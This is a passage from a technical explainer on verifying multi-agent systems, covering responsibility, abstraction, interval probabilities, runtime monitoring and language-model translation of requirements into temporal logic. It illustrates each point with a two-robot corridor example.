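If ability requires knowledge, A is no longer responsible for being late in the third case, because it could not rule out that B was still waiting. The verdict on the crashes does not change, because waiting prevents a crash wherever B is, and A could know this without seeing B.

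Most people would excuse A in the second case, but a knowledge condition on ability does not. A had a safe action and knew it was safe, but had no reason to think it needed one. To excuse A, the definition must also require that the agent knew its own action risked the outcome. Under this definition, if B knew the risk and A did not, B bears all of the responsibility instead of half. If both robots had faulty sensors, neither is responsible for a crash that either could have prevented, and the owners would have to look at the people who chose or tested the sensors.

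### Anticipating responsibility

An agent can also assess its responsibility before it acts. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) introduced this idea for an agent that chooses a fixed plan. The agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible under at least one combination of the other agents' plans. The paper also translates this check into a standard input language for planning software, so existing planners can perform it.

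De Giacomo and colleagues extend the idea to strategies that react to events. They prove that a strategy can lead to passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when it is not dominant for avoiding that outcome. A dominant strategy avoids the outcome whenever some other strategy would. A strategy can lead to inexcusable responsibility exactly when some other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against at least one. A strategy that no other strategy beats in this way is called "best-effort".

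To test for dominance, the algorithm searches for two runs, one in which the agent follows its strategy and the outcome happens, and one in which the agent acts differently and avoids it. The environment must behave identically in both until the agent's choices differ. Such a pair would also be a good explanation, because it shows what went wrong and how the agent could have prevented it. The time this test takes grows polynomially with the size of the strategy, but it can be doubly exponential in the length of the assumptions about the environment. Testing for best effort is harder, and can also take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula for the outcome.

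An agent always has a best-effort strategy, even when it has no dominant one, so it can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore consider this the most useful of the three notions for choosing a strategy.

This holds for one outcome at a time. Suppose A has one step left before its deadline and B is still waiting. If A goes, it may be inexcusably responsible for a crash, since waiting would certainly have avoided one. If A waits, it may be inexcusably responsible for being late, since going might have got it through in time. Waiting is therefore best effort only for avoiding a crash, and going only for arriving on time. Combining the two into a single requirement, "get through in time without a crash", makes going the only best-effort choice, because waiting is sure to fail. But that requirement treats a crash as no worse than a late arrival, so A still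 needs a ranking of the two outcomes.

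## When a result about the model holds in the world

When a model checker finds that a property holds in the model, the property also holds in the real corridor if the model covers everything the robots may do and the formula expresses what their owner meant. The checker can't test either condition, because it has only the model and the formula. It will miss a crash on any run the model lacks, and if the formula is wrong, it may accept a plan even though the model includes the crash.

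### Leaving out detail

Abstraction leaves details out of a model to make it small enough to check. This is safe for some requirements, provided the abstract model still has every run of the detailed one. It may also have extra runs.

Suppose each robot in the constructed corridor has a battery and stops when the battery is empty. A model that leaves out the charge level has to allow, at every step, that a robot choosing "go" may either move as before or fail for lack of power. This model includes every real run, but also some impossible ones, such as a run in which a fully charged robot fails at the first step.

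| Requirement | If the abstract model satisfies it | If the abstract model violates it |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬crash (on all runs) | It holds in the detailed model too | Undecided, because the counterexample may be impossible |
| EF done (on some run) | Undecided, because the real battery may be too small | It fails in the detailed model too |

The formula AG EF done means that the robots can always still finish. It combines "on all runs" with "on some run", so neither a true nor a false verdict on the model carries over to the world.

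*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to agents with clocks. The paper proves that if a requirement about all runs holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the detailed one, even if the requirement includes deadlines. The paper's tool removes variables from each agent's separate description, so it never has to build the huge combined model.

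They tested it on a simplified model of an election, inspired by Estonia's, in which people vote by post, online or on paper. A coercer orders voters to abstain and punishes those who disobey. The requirement was that any voter who escapes punishment has abstained, so if it holds, the coercion works. The model checker UPPAAL gave these results on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | States (4 voters, 3 candidates) | Time | Most voters before memory ran out |
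|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 79 million | 369 s | 4 |
| Without the tally and turnout | 79 million | 369 s | 4 |
| Also without each voter's method of voting | 1.3 million | 6 s | 6 |
| Also without the votes and punishments of all voters but one | 0.4 million | 5 s | 7 |

Removing the tally saved nothing, presumably because the model still stored the votes, which determine the tally. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to choose the variables automatically and recommend asking an expert on the system. In a version where people could vote again, the checker took less than a second to find a voter who escaped punishment without abstaining.

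The theorem relates one model to another, so it does not show that the detailed model matches a real election. In the model, each voter meets the coercer only once before the vote closes, but in a real election a coercer might approach the same voter twice.

### Probabilities known only within limits

With a success rate of 0.9 per attempt, both robots are through the corridor within three steps with probability 0.972, which meets a requirement of 0.97. Now suppose the owner knows only that the rate lies between 0.8 and 0.95. For a rate *p*, the probability is

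*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which ranges from 0.896 to 0.993. The requirement may still be true, but nobody can guarantee it.

The requirement fails if *p* is below about 0.8964, so the original result had very little margin. Even if the observed rate were exactly 0.9, the owner would need about 18,000 trials to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above that threshold.

An interval Markov decision process gives each probability a range instead of a single value. The only change to value iteration is that the checker first finds, for each action, the probabilities within the ranges that give the worst result, and then picks the action whose worst result is best. In the corridor the worst case is always 0.8, because a slip never helps.

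This calculation assumes that each probability can take its worst value independently of the others, which can be too pessimistic. Berthon and colleagues link probabilities in their example of two companies on a river. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its wastewater, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + *x*. If it is already high, it stays high with probability 0.75 − *x*. The unknown *x* lies between 0 and 0.25 and is the same in both probabilities.

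A company that always treats its wastewater therefore reaches high quality after two steps with probability at least (0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*), which is never below 0.375. A checker that ignored the link between the two factors would multiply their worst values and get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a valid but weaker guarantee.

### The cost of withstanding errors

Berthon and colleagues ask how hard it is to decide whether a group of agents has a strategy that works for every permitted value of the probabilities. The group may see only part of the state, and the other agents may oppose it. The difficulty depends on how the probabilities are allowed to vary.

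| What may vary | Reaching a target whatever the agents do | Any formula of probabilistic ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, by at most ε | P | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Probabilities linked by a fixed number of unknowns | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Probabilities linked by any number of unknowns | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For a problem in NP, an algorithm can verify a "yes" answer in polynomial time if it receives a suitable proof, and co-NP is the same for "no" answers. Σ₂ᴾ is like NP, except that the verification may use a solver for NP problems. Problems in ∀ℝ amount to deciding whether a condition holds for all real values of its variables. Those in Σ₃ℝ also concern real numbers, but their statements alternate "there are", "for all" and "there are".

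The middle column assumes that agents see the whole state. The upper bounds suggest that the problem is easier if an engineer can confine the doubt to a few critical components. Berthon and colleagues leave open whether the problems are as hard as the bounds allow.

The right-hand column also requires a limit on the group's memory, because the problem is undecidable without one. The memory is a small automaton, which can do more than store the last few states. Suppose an agent sees a red or blue light, waits for an unpredictable time and must then choose the door of the same colour. Two memory states are enough to remember the colour, whereas an agent that remembers only the last hundred states may have forgotten it.

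A small error can break a guarantee that has no margin. In the exact river model, one company alone can make the quality high at the next step with probability 0.5. If each probability may be off by 0.05, that figure can drop to 0.45. An error can also create transitions that the original model excludes. With such an error, the quality may fall from high to low in a single step if both companies discharge untreated wastewater.

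Allowing an error everywhere is too crude for the corridor. With ε = 0.01, robots that have already finished could crash with probability 0.01 at every later step, which makes a crash eventually certain, so an engineer would have to exempt the final states. The method covers errors in the numbers and in the moves between known states, but no value of ε adds a state that the modeller never thought of, such as one where a robot gets stuck halfway.

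### Monitoring the actual run

A runtime monitor checks a formula against the states it observes during a run, so it doesn't need a model of what might happen. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes a monitor built for unmanned helicopters that deliver medicine and food after a disaster. The monitor uses formula progression, which replaces the formula after each observed state with one that the rest of the run must satisfy.

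In the corridor, the monitor could start with F^≤3 done. If the robots are not done in the first state, the formula becomes F^≤2 done, then F^≤1 done, and so on. It becomes "true" as soon as the robots finish and "false" if they are still not done after three steps. G ¬crash stays the same until a crash makes it false. F done, which has no deadline, is a liveness requirement, so it never becomes false.

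A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The corridor model assumes that one step after a robot goes, it is either through the corridor or back at its end. If a sensor detects robot A halfway along, this assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies. A controller can then stop robot B before anything goes wrong.

The planner can supply some of these conditions. If one action produces a fact that a later action needs, the monitor checks that the fact stays true in between. In a delivery, the helicopter picks up a box at the start and puts it down at the end, so the box has to stay attached during the flight. If the monitor checked only at the end, it would detect a dropped box several minutes late.

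When a monitor in Doherty and colleagues' system raises an alarm, the helicopter cancels its plan, hovers and plans again from the new situation. If it failed to take off, it can lower its estimate of how many boxes it can lift before replanning. In simulation, the program could look up where a dropped box had landed, but Doherty and colleagues had not yet tested recovery when the helicopter had to find the box itself.

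A monitor may still detect a problem too late. A monitor for G ¬crash raises the alarm only after the robots have crashed, so a useful monitor has to detect an earlier warning sign that leaves time to react. Sensor data also takes time to arrive. Waiting longer for late data gives a more accurate estimate of the state but delays every alarm by the same amount.

Noise forces a similar compromise. A single speed reading above the limit may be an error, so Doherty and colleagues suggest the formula

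G F^≤τ (*speed* ≤ *limit*),

which raises an alarm only if every reading within an interval of length τ is too high. However, a helicopter that flies too fast almost all the time also satisfies this formula if one reading per interval is low enough.

Probabilities are harder to monitor because no finite run contradicts them. If the robots slip four or more times in ten attempts, the owner should doubt the figure of 0.9, since this would happen in only about one in 78 sets of ten attempts if the figure were correct. An alarm based on this test will therefore occasionally be false.

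### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

A monitor can miss the event it is meant to detect. Doherty and colleagues give the example of an early formula for detecting dropped boxes. It requires that whenever a box is attached and the helicopter is at least seven metres up, the box stays attached until the helicopter descends to four metres. If the box falls off at five metres during the climb, it is never attached at seven metres, so the formula holds and the monitor raises no alarm. Their better version applies from the action of attaching the box until the action of detaching it.

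A requirement of the form G (*p* → *q*) is vacuously satisfied if *p* never happens. The perfect scores for traffic rules about U-turns on the motorway arose in this way. In the corridor,

G (*breakdown* → F *report*)

holds in the five-state model, because none of its states contains a breakdown. The result is no evidence that the robots would report one.

Two simple checks can reveal whether a formula about reporting breakdowns holds only because the model has no breakdowns. The first tests EF *breakdown*, which fails in that case. The second replaces the part about reporting with something stricter, here false. If G (*breakdown* → false) also holds, the part about reporting made no difference to the result.

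Vacuous satisfaction can also be desirable. If a requirement specifies what the robots must do after a crash, the owner would like it to hold because crashes are impossible. An engineer therefore has to judge whether each case is a problem.

A plan can also satisfy a requirement by doing nothing. One rule that Doherty and colleagues gave their planner prevents it from moving boxes that are already in the right place. The empty plan obeys this rule, so the planner also needs a requirement that something happens.

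### From sentences to formulas

Most owners would describe a requirement in ordinary language, and someone has to translate it into logic. Language models can now do much of this translation. Researchers measure their accuracy by testing whether the language model's formula is equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same runs satisfy both.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, turned them into stiff English by fixed rules, and had three language models rephrase it. This gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The best translator, Claude Opus 4.7, got 68 per cent right without examples and 69 per cent with a few. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested.

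Some of the failures came from errors in the English sentences. The researchers reviewed by hand the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3 per cent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Language models therefore made mistakes both when they rephrased the sentences and when they translated them into formulas.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on three collections. The first contains errands for a robot, such as visiting a street while avoiding a parking lot. The second, based on work by Bayat and colleagues, contains formula structures absent from the training data. The third contains commands for a rover in a mine.

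| Translator | Errands (678) | New structures (1,992) | Mine rover (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| The researchers' classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The two large models ran in a data centre, only once each. The classifier is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, where it took about a second for each errand or rover command. For these, it answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place, and a simple program assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always well formed but sometimes isn't the intended one.

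The rover scores are high partly because the researchers designed the set of possible requirements themselves. Requirements from real engineering projects can be less regular. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o, already an old model, translated only 49 correctly without examples. It missed timing that the text only implied, and it translated "unless" as a plain negation when it should have used "until".

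In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa report nearly perfect results on most of their requirements and persistent errors on a few. On one of those few, the models often swapped the "if" and "then" parts. The paper's measure counts a requirement as solved if any of several attempts is correct, which helps a user only if someone can tell which attempt is correct.

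Both kinds of mistake would matter in the corridor:

| Sentence | Intended formula | Mistaken formula |
|---|---|---|
| A goes only if B is through | G (*A goes* → *B through*) | G (*B through* → *A goes*) |
| A waits unless B calls it | (*A waits* U *call*) ∨ G *A waits* | G (¬*call* → *A waits*) |

The first mistake is dangerous. If both robots go at once and crash, B never gets through, so the mistaken formula holds vacuously, and a model checker would correctly report that the plan "both go at once" satisfies it. The second is a nuisance, because A would have to stop again as soon as the call ended.

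Restricting the output to valid syntax does not prevent either mistake, because both formulas are well formed. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines such a restriction with examples of similar translations, and the combination improved the accuracy of small language models, especially those with little knowledge of LTL.

Outside a test there is no reference formula, so the user has to judge the translation. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Their software builds a controller only after the user confirms, using a finite abstraction of the system's continuous movements. This should catch a reversed "if … then" if the user reads carefully, but it is less helpful for a formula with many nested operators. Showing the user a few runs that satisfy the formula could also help, because one of those runs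 might be the crash in the case of the first mistake in the table.

Translating laws into formulas raises a further problem, because a formula may have to specify something the law leaves open, such as the reaction time in a rule about safe distances.

### When a learned system chooses the actions

If a language model proposes a plan and a model checker approves it, as in the work of Aruta, Malvone and colleagues with Qwen3-32B, the guarantee is as good as for any other plan. But it covers only the plan the checker examined, so if the language model changes the plan while the robot is moving, the new plan needs its own check.

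The formula may also come from a language model. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 translates the commands for the mine rover, and the planner always satisfies the formula it receives. At 97.2 per cent accuracy, about 17 of the 599 formulas do not match what the user meant. The planner will still satisfy those 17, but the rover may not do what the user wanted.

A checker can also verify a learned policy that no longer changes. It looks up the policy's action in each state of the model and then examines the resulting runs. Further training may change the policy's choices, so the check has to be repeated afterwards. If the model has too many states for this, a shield can block forbidden actions while the agent is running. That protection depends on the shield's own model being accurate and on a safe action always being available.

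If a language model also does the checking, its approval is a prediction rather than a proof. Nguyen and colleagues use a team of language models to judge whether a company may use personal data. They split a plan into separate actions and judge each one on its own, which can miss requirements that concern the whole run. For instance, whether a company has destroyed the data it collected illegally depends on what it does later. The team's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than a single language model's did, which can help people decide which cases to review. The team took 9.3 seconds per case, compared with 1.4 for the single model.

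Learned systems often supply the facts that agents act on, as well as choosing the actions. Suppose A follows the rule "go only when the camera reports that B is through", while B goes at every step until it is through. If the camera wrongly reports that B is through in one per cent of the steps where both robots are waiting, A sometimes goes too early, and the probability of a crash is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9), or about 1.1 per cent. A check can find this risk only if the model includes the camera's errors, and their rate has to come from tests in conditions like those of the real corridor.
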